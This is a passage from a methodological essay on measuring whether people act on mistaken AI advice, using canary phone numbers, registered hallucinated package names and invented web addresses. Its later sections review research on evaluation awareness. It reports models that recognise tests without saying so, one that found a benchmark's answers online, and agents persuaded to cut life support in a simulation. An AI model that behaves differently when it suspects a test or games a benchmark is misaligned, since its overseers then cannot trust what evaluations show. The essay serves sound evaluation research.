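ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey*, the university's own account, says that the most successful scam caused a breach for "20% (of 60 people who continued with the call)". But in the paper, the 20% refers to the 60 out of 300 people who continued, and 35 of those 300 entered a digit.

The counting rule also affects comparisons between groups. Among people who heard the lawsuit message in the same synthetic voice, 12 out of 300 were possibly tricked when the call came from a toll-free number, compared with 2 out of 300 when it came from a Washington area code. That difference was significant after a correction for testing seven hypotheses. Counting everyone who entered a digit would have given 15 and 6, and the difference would not have been significant after the same correction.

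A tester should replace a toll-free number with another toll-free number, and a local number with one from the same area. People may judge a number by its first few digits, and a replacement that looks more official than the original could lead more people to call.

The supposed caller made a much bigger difference. In the groups the researchers compared, calls about pay or a bonus possibly tricked 39 out of 600 people, while calls about tax possibly tricked 3 out of 600. The abstract describes the "spoofed Caller ID" as a key factor, but the evidence for that is weaker. The count was 31 out of 300 when the phone's screen showed the name "W-2 Administration" and 21 out of 300 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

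Asking for only four digits protected the staff but also changed how they behaved. Two people said the short request helped convince them. Two others said it made them suspicious, because a real payroll office would have needed the whole number. A canary line could therefore raise or lower the count by asking for less than a scammer would.

### Receiving a call and making one

Like phishing emails, these calls came uninvited, whereas someone who acts on an AI system's advice makes the call herself. Much of the staff's suspicion was about being called. When Tu and colleagues asked why the scam had failed to convince them, people said 16 times that the IRS or the university wouldn't make a call like that, and two more said they would never enter their Social Security number on an incoming call. The traveller doesn't have this reason for doubt, because she chose the number and expects the refund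 line to ask about her booking.

For that reason, people who call a wrong number are probably more willing to give their details than people who answer an unexpected call. Rivlin had doubts and questioned some of the fees, but he still gave his card number. One case can't show how much more willing callers are. The 3.7% is also a poor estimate of uptake for AI advice, because most of the 3,000 never picked up the phone.

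A few of the staff, 112 people or 3.7% by the paper's count, did return a missed call. Each group was called from a separate number, so these callers heard the recording for their own group. The bonus message brought the most return calls, 25. These callers are the study's closest match to the traveller, but the published tables don't show how many of them entered a digit, so a tester should log incoming and outgoing calls separately.

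The experiment also shows how quickly people share suspicions. The university's journalism school spotted the scam within three hours of the first call and later emailed all its staff a warning. Tu and colleagues saw no clear drop in responses, because the school made up less than 2% of their sample. If a tester recruits participants who know each other, one who becomes suspicious could warn the others and distort the count.

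### Stray calls and earlier owners

Some calls to a canary number will have nothing to do with the test. Robocalls, which are automated sales and scam calls, reach unadvertised numbers too. *Who's Calling?* (2020), a study of robocalls, describes operations that fake a caller number with the same first six digits as the number they are calling, so that the call seems to come from a neighbour.

For a tester in North America, a call from a number that shares six digits with the canary number is probably automated, because participants spread across the country will rarely have such a number. Blocking known robocall numbers will help less, since most campaigns rarely use the same number twice. The researchers found no evidence that answering unwanted calls leads to more of them, so the tester can safely let the recording answer every call.

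A canary number may also get calls meant for an earlier owner, such as a plumber, because telephone companies give old numbers to new customers. AI systems can make this worse by giving the number out. Fernando has had his number only since 2021 and suspects that it used to belong to a business, which would explain why chatbots give it out. But Google and one of the researchers who spoke to La Nación think that Gemini made it up. A normal Google search for the number finds nothing, even though chatbots give it out, so searching for a number before a study can't prove that it won't get unrelated calls.

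It's safer to test the numbers by leaving them connected for a week or two before the study and dropping any that ring. As with links, the tester can also estimate the rate of strays by logging a few numbers that no participant ever sees. Suppose 60 of 200 participants' numbers (30%) receive a call within the 72-hour limit, and so do 4 of 50 unused numbers (8%). Some of the 60 calls must be strays. If strays are equally likely on every number, the corrected uptake is:

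uptake = (0.30 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.08) = 0.24

The corrected figure is 24%. The 8% comes from only 50 unused numbers, so the true rate of stray calls could easily be 3% or 15%. Asking callers to press a key works better than correcting the figure, because few robocalls or people trying to reach a plumber will press 4 to claim for a cancelled flight. The tester can also ask participants for their telephone numbers at the start and look for matches in the log, although this misses anyone who calls from another phone.

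Telephone numbers reserved for films and television, such as 555-0100 to 555-0199 in North America, are suitable only for a test that counts taps on the screen. Nobody has ever owned them, so they shouldn't attract stray calls, but they don't connect, so the log would stay empty however many people called. An AI adviser may also recognise them as fictional.

### Callers who need help at once

Some callers will have an urgent problem. A traveller whose flight leaves in two hours may call the refund line because it is the only airline number she has. The recording should therefore offer an urgent option first, such as "If you are travelling today, press 0", that reads out the real number or connects her to it. The counting rule should include anyone who presses 0 after hearing the words "refund line", because they have still acted on the advice.

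The recording should be short. Twenty seconds of greeting, one key press and one request for a reference are enough to fill every row of the table above, and callers can hear the correction within a minute. Some people will hang up before then and still believe they have the right number. If each participant has a separate canary number, the tester can identify these people and send them the airline's real number in the chat.

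Some questions are too urgent for even a minute's delay. Fernando told La Nación he was worried that an AI system might give out his number to people asking about drugs or suicide. A tester who substituted a canary number for that of a crisis line, a poisons service or a bank's stolen-card line would create the same danger. Replacing a scammer's number with a harmless recording helps the caller only if she can safely wait. For emergencies, the software should replace a wrong number with the correct one and record only that the adviser made the mistake.

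## Package and web names invented by AI systems

All the stand-ins so far need recruited participants, and most need a way to get the tester's number or address into the advice. Tests that use software packages can avoid both requirements. AI coding assistants sometimes tell programmers to install a package (a bundle of ready-made code) that doesn't exist. A researcher can register the missing name, upload an empty package under it, and count how often somebody fetches it.

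This works because programmers install packages by name from public registries. Python programmers mostly use one called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either. When a programmer types an install command, her computer requests the named package from the registry. If the package doesn't exist, she gets an error message and has reason to doubt the advice. If it does exist, her computer downloads it and the package's download count goes up by one.

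This stand-in is unusually close to the real act. The programmer types the same command that would have installed a harmful package, on her own computer and for her own work. Installation is also the right step to count, since a malicious package can run its code at that point. The AI makes the mistake itself, so the tester doesn't have to change its answer. However, the tester learns almost nothing about who fetched the package or why, and nobody who fetches it has agreed to take part in a test.

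### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso Security, noticed that AI models kept telling people to install a Python package called "huggingface-cli". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool of that name, but it comes with a package called "huggingface_hub". In December 2023 Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name. He reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months.

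He also uploaded a dummy package called "blabladsa123" to see how many downloads came from security scanners. He doesn't give the dummy's download count, so readers can't check how he arrived at 30,000. Two other accounts, *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 731*, put that figure at more than 15,000.

The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) attributes the downloads to the AI's bad advice. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* calls the cause unclear, which seems right. A programmer who knows that the tool is called "huggingface-cli" could easily guess that the package has the same name, without asking an AI system.

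Others copied the name from a document. By February 2024, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project at the Chinese company Alibaba, included a step to install Lanyado's package. The upload may have helped the mistake spread, because anyone who tested that step before December would have seen an error, but afterwards the installation succeeded.

### A name in 237 repositories

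The origin of a 2026 case is better documented. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of the security company Aikido, describes an npm package called "react-codeshift" that nobody had published. The name combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to a single upload in October 2025 of 47 AI-written "agent skills", which are files that tell AI coding agents how to do a task.

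By the time he registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 code repositories on GitHub. About 100 of these were direct copies of the original, and one user had put the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, so the total doesn't show how many people independently received the same bad advice.

The empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen says an unused package typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from security scanners and mirrors (servers that copy the whole registry), and none after that. He concludes that the later downloads came from AI agents following the skill files.

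It is plausible that agents downloaded the package, but the download count is the same whether an agent or a person ran the command. If agents did download it, one AI system was acting on another's mistake, and the downloads provide little evidence about human judgement.

### How often the same name comes back

A registered name collects downloads only if AI systems keep recommending it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) did the first large study of invented package names in *We Have a Package for You!*, generating 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

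The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. This test overstates how often different people would see the same name, because they wouldn't all phrase their question identically. Also, 81% of the invented names came from only one model.

In the newest replication, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages in those answers didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. Churilov didn't test AI agents that look up packages before answering, which might make far fewer mistakes.

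All five models invented the same 104 names. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 names in the study but about 42% of the models' mentions of invented packages. A few invented names therefore come up often enough for a tester to use, though most are rare.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) is less encouraging for testers. It tested newer models on prompts from real chatbot conversations and found that they tended to invent one-off names rather than shared ones. This is compatible with Churilov's result, since those models also invented many names that they didn't all share. Small models make far more mistakes. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the packages it named.

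Churilov's corrections to his paper show why a tester should check a name carefully. An earlier version reported 127 shared names. Some of these came from correct code for packages whose internal name differs from the name programmers use to install them, and others belonged to packages that already existed.

A missing package may also have existed in the past, and old projects may still request it. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries later removed.

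### What a download count proves

Several kinds of software download packages. Mirrors copy them, scanners check them for malware, and build servers (machines that assemble and test a program whenever its code changes) may download the same package every time they run. One programmer can also install a package on more than one computer.

*SpellBound* (2020), a study of misleading package names, warns that download counts overstate how many people installed a package. It suggests that packages with fewer than 350 downloads a week may never have had a real user. By that standard, huggingface-cli had real users, because even 15,000 downloads in three months is more than 1,100 a week. After its first day, react-codeshift got about 17 downloads a week.

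Eriksen's lower estimate of background downloads may suit new, empty packages better. *npx Confusion* lists other missing names that Eriksen registered, four of which had only 83 to 99 downloads in total. If unused packages get almost no downloads after the first day, 12 downloads in five days are probably more than background. But a single automated tool that checked react-codeshift a few times a day would produce the same pattern.

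*npx Confusion* also shows that a missing package can attract many downloads without any AI advice. Eriksen found the names in software documentation and code, not in AI answers. His 128 packages had 121,539 downloads in seven months, including 48,356 for "openapi-generator-cli". The real package has a longer name, so the mix-up is similar to the one with huggingface-cli. Some of the people who downloaded these packages may still have got the name from an AI system.

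### Subtracting a baseline package

To account for automatic downloads by mirrors and scanners, the tester also uploads a *baseline package*, an empty package whose name no AI system recommends. It goes to the same registry on the same day as the main package. Both should have the same number of releases, because Eriksen finds that each new release attracts another 60 to 100 automatic downloads. Before uploading the baseline package, the tester should ask several AI systems the relevant programming questions and check that none of them suggests its name.

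The name should look like a real package's name. A gibberish name such as "blabladsa123" will attract mirrors and scanners, but nobody will guess it or type it by accident. Typing errors could matter a lot, since 54 of Churilov's 104 shared names were one character away from a real package's name. It's best not to use names that close in a test.

Suppose a tester registers one name that AI systems recommend and one baseline name, and gets these counts:

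| Period | Recommended name | Baseline name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 92 | 85 | 7 |
| Next 89 days | 1,388 | 45 | 1,343 |
| Total | 1,480 | 130 | 1,350 |

Subtracting the baseline leaves 1,350 downloads. With only one baseline package, the tester can't tell whether its 130 downloads are typical. If five baseline packages had between 90 and 210 downloads each, the corrected figure would be between 1,270 and 1,390.

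The number of people is much less certain. The 1,350 downloads could come from 1,350 programmers who each installed the package once, 450 who each installed it three times, or 15 build servers that each fetched it every night for 90 days. Downloads of the baseline package don't show which, because no project uses that package, so build servers have no reason to fetch it.

The tester could add code that reports which computer installed the package, but the package would then no longer be empty and would collect data from strangers' machines.

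### How many people saw the advice?

A download count can't show uptake by itself because it doesn't measure how many people received the advice. Churilov's figures allow a rough calculation. On average, each of the 104 shared names came up about once in every 7,700 answers. If programmers asked AI systems 10 million similar questions during the test, about 1,300 answers would contain the recommended name. The 1,350 downloads would then put uptake above 100%, so some must have been repeats or had another cause. With 100 million questions, uptake would be at most about 10%.

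Only the companies that run the AI systems know the real number of questions. They could count the answers that contained the name, and the registry could count the downloads. The registry would not need the empty package, because its servers also receive the requests that fail. Counting failed requests would avoid the problem with Alibaba's instructions, since the command would still produce an error.

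A tester without access to those records can still look for evidence that AI advice caused the downloads, for example by registering several invented names that AI systems recommend at different rates. If the names recommended most often also get the most downloads, AI advice is a more likely explanation than guesswork. This wouldn't prove that AI advice was the cause, because a name that is easy for a model to invent may also be easy for a person to guess.

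The timing of downloads can show whether people are involved. Downloads of Eriksen's packages dipped in late December, as they would if they depended on people being at work. The dip doesn't show where those people found the names.

### Invented web addresses

AI systems also invent web addresses, but there is less evidence about whether people follow them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 53,090 addresses cited by ten AI models and research agents. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. Most of these probably never existed. The study didn't measure whether anyone tried to visit them.

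If the invented page is on a real website, the owner can measure visits without building anything. Suppose an AI system sends the traveller to a nonexistent refund page on the airline's site. She sees an error message, and the airline's server logs the request, often along with the website she came from. Ahrefs' *New Study* used such records from the software company's free web analytics tool to find visits from AI assistants.

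*How to Find Pages on Your Site That ChatGPT May Be Hallucinating*, by the marketing firm Go Fish Digital, analysed more than 18,000 visits from ChatGPT and found that nearly 3.35% of the addresses didn't exist. That figure includes pages that a site has since removed as well as invented ones. It doesn't measure how often people act on a wrong address, because it leaves out everyone who received one and didn't click.

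When an AI system invents the whole site name, the tester has to register it. It then works as a honeypot URL and, like any other, gets visits from software that can be mistaken for visits from people. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls an invented site name a "phantom domain" if an attacker has taken it over or could do so.

*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that AI-written code can refer to websites and GitHub accounts that don't exist. If a programmer uses that code without checking it, her program may contact the invented site every time it runs, so a thousand visits could come from one person who followed the advice once.

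## Keeping the stand-in hidden from the AI adviser

Most stand-ins have to look real to the adviser as well as the participant. The adviser may read the tester's phone number in its instructions, open the tester's refund page, or search for either online. A *leak* is anything that reveals to the adviser or the participant that the endpoint belongs to a test.

Suppose an adviser would normally give a traveller a wrong refund number without expressing any doubt. If it suspects a test, it may say that it isn't sure, decline to give a number, or check the airline's website and find the right one. Fewer travellers then get the wrong number, and those who do may also be told that it could be wrong, which makes them less likely to call it. If 40 of every 100 travellers normally get the wrong number and 30% of those call it, 12 people call. If only 28 get it when the adviser suspects a test, and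 20% of those call, fewer than six people call and the test misses more than half of the harm.

The error can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An adviser that thinks the airline is invented might be more likely to make up a telephone number.

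Evaluation awareness has already disrupted real assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading AI model was misaligned because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Where the adviser meets the stand-in

What the adviser can notice depends on whether the tester plants the stand-in in a source, writes it into the instructions, or swaps it in after the adviser has answered.

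| Possible leak | Planted in a source | Written into the instructions | Substituted after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names and numbers | Adviser reads them before answering | Adviser reads them before answering | Adviser reads them only if the participant repeats them |
| The stand-in page | Adviser may open it before answering | Adviser may open it before answering | Adviser can open it only if the participant sends the link back |
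| No history or search results | Any adviser that searches can notice | Any adviser that searches can notice | Adviser can notice only if the participant repeats the name or number |
| Public plans and code | Any adviser that searches can find them | Any adviser that searches can find them | Any adviser that searches can find them |
| Participant repeats the number | No new leak | No new leak | Adviser sees a number it never gave |

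Substitution is the safest of these placements for the first answer, because the adviser writes that answer before the stand-in appears in the conversation. The risk arises if the participant asks a follow-up question.

### Names and numbers that appear only in tests

The domain example.com, phone numbers reserved for films and developers' sample card numbers are safe to use because they can't belong to anyone. But such details appear in many manuals and code samples that AI models are trained on, so one in an adviser's instructions is a strong hint that the refund line isn't real.

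Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, looked at the reasons models give for thinking that a prompt is a test. They showed six small models 400 prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and asked the models to classify each prompt and explain why. Another AI model then sorted the explanations into four groups: exam-like formatting, memory of a known benchmark, reasoning about the prompt's purpose, and "synthetic inputs". The last group covers names that seem invented for an assessment, and its examples include mock websites.

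In smaller models, with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and synthetic inputs made up more than 90% of the reasons. In models with around 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and most of the rest were memory and reasoning about the prompt's purpose. Singh and Chaudhary don't give a separate figure for mock websites. The researchers had also asked the models to look for signs of a test.

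Commercial chatbots are usually much larger than these models, so if the trend continues, they will rely less on a single suspicious name and more on whether the whole situation makes sense. Cleaning up the text only partly solved the problem even for the small models. When Singh and Chaudhary had an AI model rewrite 200 prompts to remove the telltale wording, the small models' classification changed from "test" to "real use" about 48% of the time.

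The obvious giveaways are still easy to avoid. The tester should rent an ordinary telephone number, register an ordinary site name, and give any invented traveller a plausible name and a booking reference of the right length. Nothing the adviser reads needs to include a card number.

### When the adviser opens the page

An adviser with web access can see details of the refund page that a traveller would miss, such as file names and code comments. Emelyanov and colleagues call the page names on their mock websites neutral, but the names begin with "bench_", as in "bench_hotel_search". This does no harm in a test of whether an agent can use a website, but on a stand-in, an adviser could easily take "bench" to be short for "benchmark".

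The most detailed account of what AI agents notice comes from an experiment without websites, by Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked to kill?* Agents ran the life-support systems of a simulated lunar habitat with a crew of four. In early runs they worked out that it was a simulation, and their reports mentioned the signs they had noticed:

- Equipment readings were zero at the start, because the simulated plant hadn't run yet.
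- Timestamps counted up from zero instead of showing a date.
- The crew had placeholder names.
- The clock was frozen, so two readings in a row had the same time.
- The sensor names and reporting style matched a simulator that one agent recognised.

In another early run, an agent read files outside its workspace and found the researcher's attack message, which was labeled as test material.

A stand-in website can have the same faults. For example, a mock booking site may show every train as empty, and a refund page may give the same "last updated" time on every visit. Before the study, the tester can ask several AI models to inspect the site and list anything that suggests a test. Being asked this makes the models more suspicious than an adviser would normally be, which helps find faults.

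After Habdank corrected the faults, the agents almost stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports. The words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in only three reports across 672 runs, and the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of them. Some models also produced a reasoning trace, a record of their thinking before they act. Grok 4.7's trace contained one of these words or "simulating" in 54 of 72 runs before anything unusual had happened, compared with 11 of 140 runs for the older Grok 4.6. The count is rough, because an agent can use the word "simulated" without meaning that its surroundings are fake, but a tester who read only the reports would have thought the problem was solved.

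The message that reveals the test can also expose it to the adviser. An AI agent that fills in the refund form for the traveller may reach a page saying "this was a test" and pass that on to her. If the tester runs the chat software, it's better to show the participant the explanation in the chat window without sending it to the adviser.

Showing AI visitors a different page from the one people see would hide some of these signs. But if the traveller asks the adviser what the page says, its answer won't match what is on her screen.

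### A site with no past

Domain registration dates are public, and an adviser that searches for a new refund site will find no reviews, news or links from the airline. Whether this gives away the test depends on what the stand-in replaces. A scammer's site may also be only a few weeks old, so an adviser that distrusts the stand-in because of its age might well have distrusted the scam site too.

A search for a scammer's telephone number usually finds the company's name next to it, because scammers post the two together, whereas a search for a canary number finds nothing. But if the adviser made up the original number, a search for that would probably have found nothing either, so the canary number is a good match.

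A tester can register a site name several months early and put some ordinary content on it. Posting a canary number around the web to give it a history would be a mistake, because strangers would find it and call. If the tester controls the adviser's search tool, the tool can return prepared results that nobody else sees. The adviser might find those results suspicious too, so they need as much care as the page.

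### Plans and code on the public web

A preregistered plan for the refund-line test would contain the question, the counting rule and perhaps the telephone number. An ethics page might describe the study in plain English, and the code for the mock site might be in a public repository. An adviser that searches the web can find all of these, however the tester places the stand-in.

AI models can detect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that one of its models had used web search to identify the benchmark it was being tested on. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, this happened in two of 1,266 tasks that asked for hard-to-find information. The model treated the question as a possible test partly because it was so specific, then identified the benchmark and found the answers online. The same approach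 failed in 16 other tasks.

The risk is probably much smaller for a refund question. The model in Anthropic's report had already made hundreds of failed searches, whereas a chatbot usually makes only a few before it gives someone a telephone number. But testers make the test easier to recognise if they choose obscure questions because the adviser tends to get them wrong.

Testers can preregister a study without revealing the stand-in to the AI adviser, because some registries record the date of a plan but keep its contents private until the study ends. Testers can also keep the code private during the study, leave the telephone number off the ethics page and ask search engines not to list that page. Once the results are public, they should stop using the numbers and site names, since newer models may have been trained on text that mentions them.

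### When the participant repeats the number

With substitution, the software has to reverse the swap whenever the traveller repeats the number to the adviser. Searching for an exact match can miss these repeats, because she may type "+44 2079460321" where the adviser wrote "020 7946 0321", or ask about "the one ending in 321". She may also send a screenshot or read the number aloud in a voice chat.

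If the software misses any of these, the adviser receives a number it never gave. It may say so, which would alert the traveller as well. The software should compare only the digits, allow for country codes, and hold back any image or recording it can't check. It should also log each case it couldn't handle, so the tester can report how many conversations this affected.

Restoring a web address can cause a different mismatch. Suppose the adviser invented a refund site and the traveller, who has the tester's working page open, asks whether the site is genuine. The software restores the invented address, and the adviser tries to open it and replies that the site doesn't exist. The adviser would have done the same in ordinary use, but the traveller now has reason to wonder why the page works for her.

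The participant may also describe what happened instead of repeating the number. "It told me to press 4" is harmless, but swapping numbers won't remove the disclosure in "it said this was a test." Participants who know they are in a study may mention that too. In either case, the software can end the chat, or it can pass the message on and mark everything after it as compromised.

### An ordinary question in an unusual setting

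Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, distinguish two causes of suspicion. One is the task a model has to do, and the other is the environment in which it does it, such as the user's messages and the results its tools return (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

They tested this with records of their colleagues' real work with a coding assistant. They summarised the tasks in those records and ran them again in a simulated environment, where another AI model played the user and made up the tool results, so only the environment differed. They then showed models one real and one simulated record and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

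The same environment didn't disguise tasks that were suspicious in themselves. The researchers also gave the models chances to sabotage AI safety research, and the models could tell the records of these tests from real ones. Their reasoning often mentioned how sensitive the situation was.

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by a task matters less if people give the model the same task in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. This helps the refund line, since travellers do ask chatbots for refund numbers. As long as participants ask in their own words, the tester can concentrate on the environment, meaning the page, the number, the search results and the instructions.

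Making the environment convincing is getting harder. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models cybersecurity challenges in 100 simulated scenarios. In a majority of runs, most of the models considered whether internet services such as the code-sharing site GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

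GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. The researchers left Astra out of a related experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

These rates probably overstate the risk for a refund question. Cybersecurity challenges often contain simulated services, so a model has good reason to consider whether a service is real, and the models worked for much longer than a chatbot does on one answer. But the examples show that a realistic detail won't always convince a model. In one run, Mythos 5 concluded from a genuine-looking security certificate that it had reached the real GitHub, but in another it concluded that the certificate was part of the simulation.

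### Reading the adviser's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search this reasoning for signs of suspicion. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives "This appears to be a test" as an example. Testers usually have another AI model scan the text. Souly and colleagues also had people check the passages the scanning model flagged.

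The tester needs a rule for what counts as suspicion. Heidari and colleagues used four grades: no awareness, weak or ambiguous awareness, explicit awareness, and a deliberate change of behaviour because of it. They told the scanning model to choose the lower grade when it was unsure. Järviniemi and colleagues counted a model as considering the idea if it wondered whether GitHub was simulated, and as stating it if it went on to treat the idea as true. On the refund line, "this number might be a placeholder" would count as considering, and "this number is a placeholder" as stating.

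The count also needs a baseline, because models mention tests in ordinary conversations too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B said it might be under evaluation in 9.5% of conversations from a collection of real chats. Some of those users may have been testing the model they were talking to. If an adviser mentions a test in 12% of conversations with the stand-in and 10% of conversations without it, the stand-in explains little of the suspicion.

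A count can also be low because the tester can't see the model's reasoning. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The figure for GPT-5 was zero, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning.

Even with full access, a model may recognise a test and not mention it. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The rate at which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions, while the rate at which it recognised tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. A tester who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. Mythos 5 showed a similar gap in the cybersecurity scenarios. In 2% of runs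 it considered whether its alignment was being tested, but when the researchers asked, it identified that purpose in 45%.

### Asking the adviser directly

Asking can therefore uncover suspicion that doesn't appear in the reasoning. The tester should ask only after the conversation has ended, and in a copy of it, because the question itself suggests a test. Since the question could also prompt the suspicion, a "yes" shows only that the conversation contained enough signs for the adviser to recognize a test, not that it suspected one when it gave the refund number.

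Li and colleagues provide the most careful method for asking a model whether a conversation is a test. They show the model records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and ask which kind each one is. They start with 20 differently worded questions and choose up to five that work best for that model. Some of the questions avoid the word "evaluation" and ask, for example, whether the interaction seems to have emerged naturally.

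They tested 12 models and scored each by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

Question wording that worked well for one model could do little better than chance on another, so a tester who uses the same question for two advisers may wrongly conclude that one of them notices less. The choice of AI system in the real conversations also matters, because every model that Li and colleagues studied judged records from Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. The real conversations should therefore come from the same adviser as the test conversations, or at least from the same model family.

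For a stand-in, the side-by-side comparison that Souly and colleagues used is simpler. The tester prepares 200 pairs of conversations, each pair identical except that one conversation contains the stand-in, then shuffles the order within each pair and asks the adviser which one comes from a test. If the adviser is right about half the time, it can't spot the stand-in. With 200 pairs, a rate above 57% would be hard to explain by luck.

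Measuring a model's internal activity isn't yet a good substitute for asking it. Measurement requires access that companies rarely give to outsiders, and the results are discouraging. In six open models, Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal that distinguished test prompts from real ones, but it was almost uncorrelated with whether the model mentioned a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of internal measurement they tried could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

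### Does suspicion change the advice?

A tester could object that hiding the stand-in matters only if an adviser that suspects a test answers differently, and there is some evidence that it may not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested.

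Habdank's lunar habitat experiment supports the same conclusion. An attacker sent messages trying to persuade the agents to switch off life support. Grok 4.7 did so in all six runs where the instructions presented these messages as its own assignment, and in none of the six where they presented them as coming from a peer. In five of the six traces in each group, the agent had already mentioned a simulation, so recognizing one can't explain the difference. With only six runs in each group, though, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

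Other researchers have found larger effects. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* describes experiments in which Abdelnabi and Salem altered the internal signals associated with test awareness, which changed how often models complied with harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues also cite evidence that models that mention being tested often behave more safely.

These results are compatible. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Knecht's team inserted statements about being tested into models' reasoning or removed them, and saw at most small changes in the answers. This shows that the statement itself has little influence, but recognising a test may still have some, because a model may recognise one without writing it down. None of these experiments measured whether a suspicious adviser gives false guidance about refunds or medicines less often, so a tester can't safely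 assume that it does or that it doesn't.

Comparing answers avoids the need to know what the adviser noticed. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found influences that models didn't disclose. They sent models prompts that differed in one detail, many times each, and compared the answers. In one case, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was OpenAI. It mostly didn't disclose this influence, so only the comparison could reveal it.

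### The same questions with and without the stand-in

The tester runs the same conversations twice, once with the stand-in and once without it. The tester writes the traveller's messages in advance, including a follow-up such as "Are you sure that's the right number?", so no participants are needed and nobody can act on a wrong answer. Graders who don't know which version they are reading then decide whether each conversation contains false guidance.

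The adviser must have the same opportunity to make a mistake in the versions with and without the stand-in. With substitution, the tester switches the swap on for one version and off for the other. If the tester writes a wrong number into the instructions, the version without the stand-in must also contain a wrong number, but one unrelated to the test. If the number were left out, the comparison would measure the effect of the instruction, not the leak. The same applies to a planted page, which the tester should show only to the adviser.

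Both versions of the prompt should also have the same layout. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites research by Devbunova showing that a common internal measure of test awareness mainly picks up a prompt's format. If one version uses a table and the other a chatty paragraph, a difference in the answers may come from the format rather than the stand-in.

Suppose a tester uses substitution and runs 400 conversations of each kind. In each one, the scripted traveller repeats the number she received and asks whether it is right. Without the stand-in, the adviser gives a wrong number and stands by it in 160 conversations, or 40%. With the stand-in, it does so in 112, or 28%. The gap is 12 percentage points, and its uncertainty is:

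standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 400 + 0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.033

95% margin of error = 1.96 × 0.033 ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points

The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about 5 to 19 points. The stand-in is almost certainly changing the adviser's behaviour, and it removes between a seventh and nearly half of the false guidance. The tester can read the conversations to find out why. If the adviser mostly backs down when the traveller types the number without spaces, the software is probably failing to restore it. The tester can fix that and run the comparison again.

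Multiplying the result back up to 40% would be a poor alternative to fixing the leak. The 112 remaining conversations may be the ones in which the adviser was most confident, and people may be more likely to act on confident advice. In other conversations the adviser may still give the wrong number but add a warning, which makes people less likely to act. Graders should therefore also record how certain each answer sounds.

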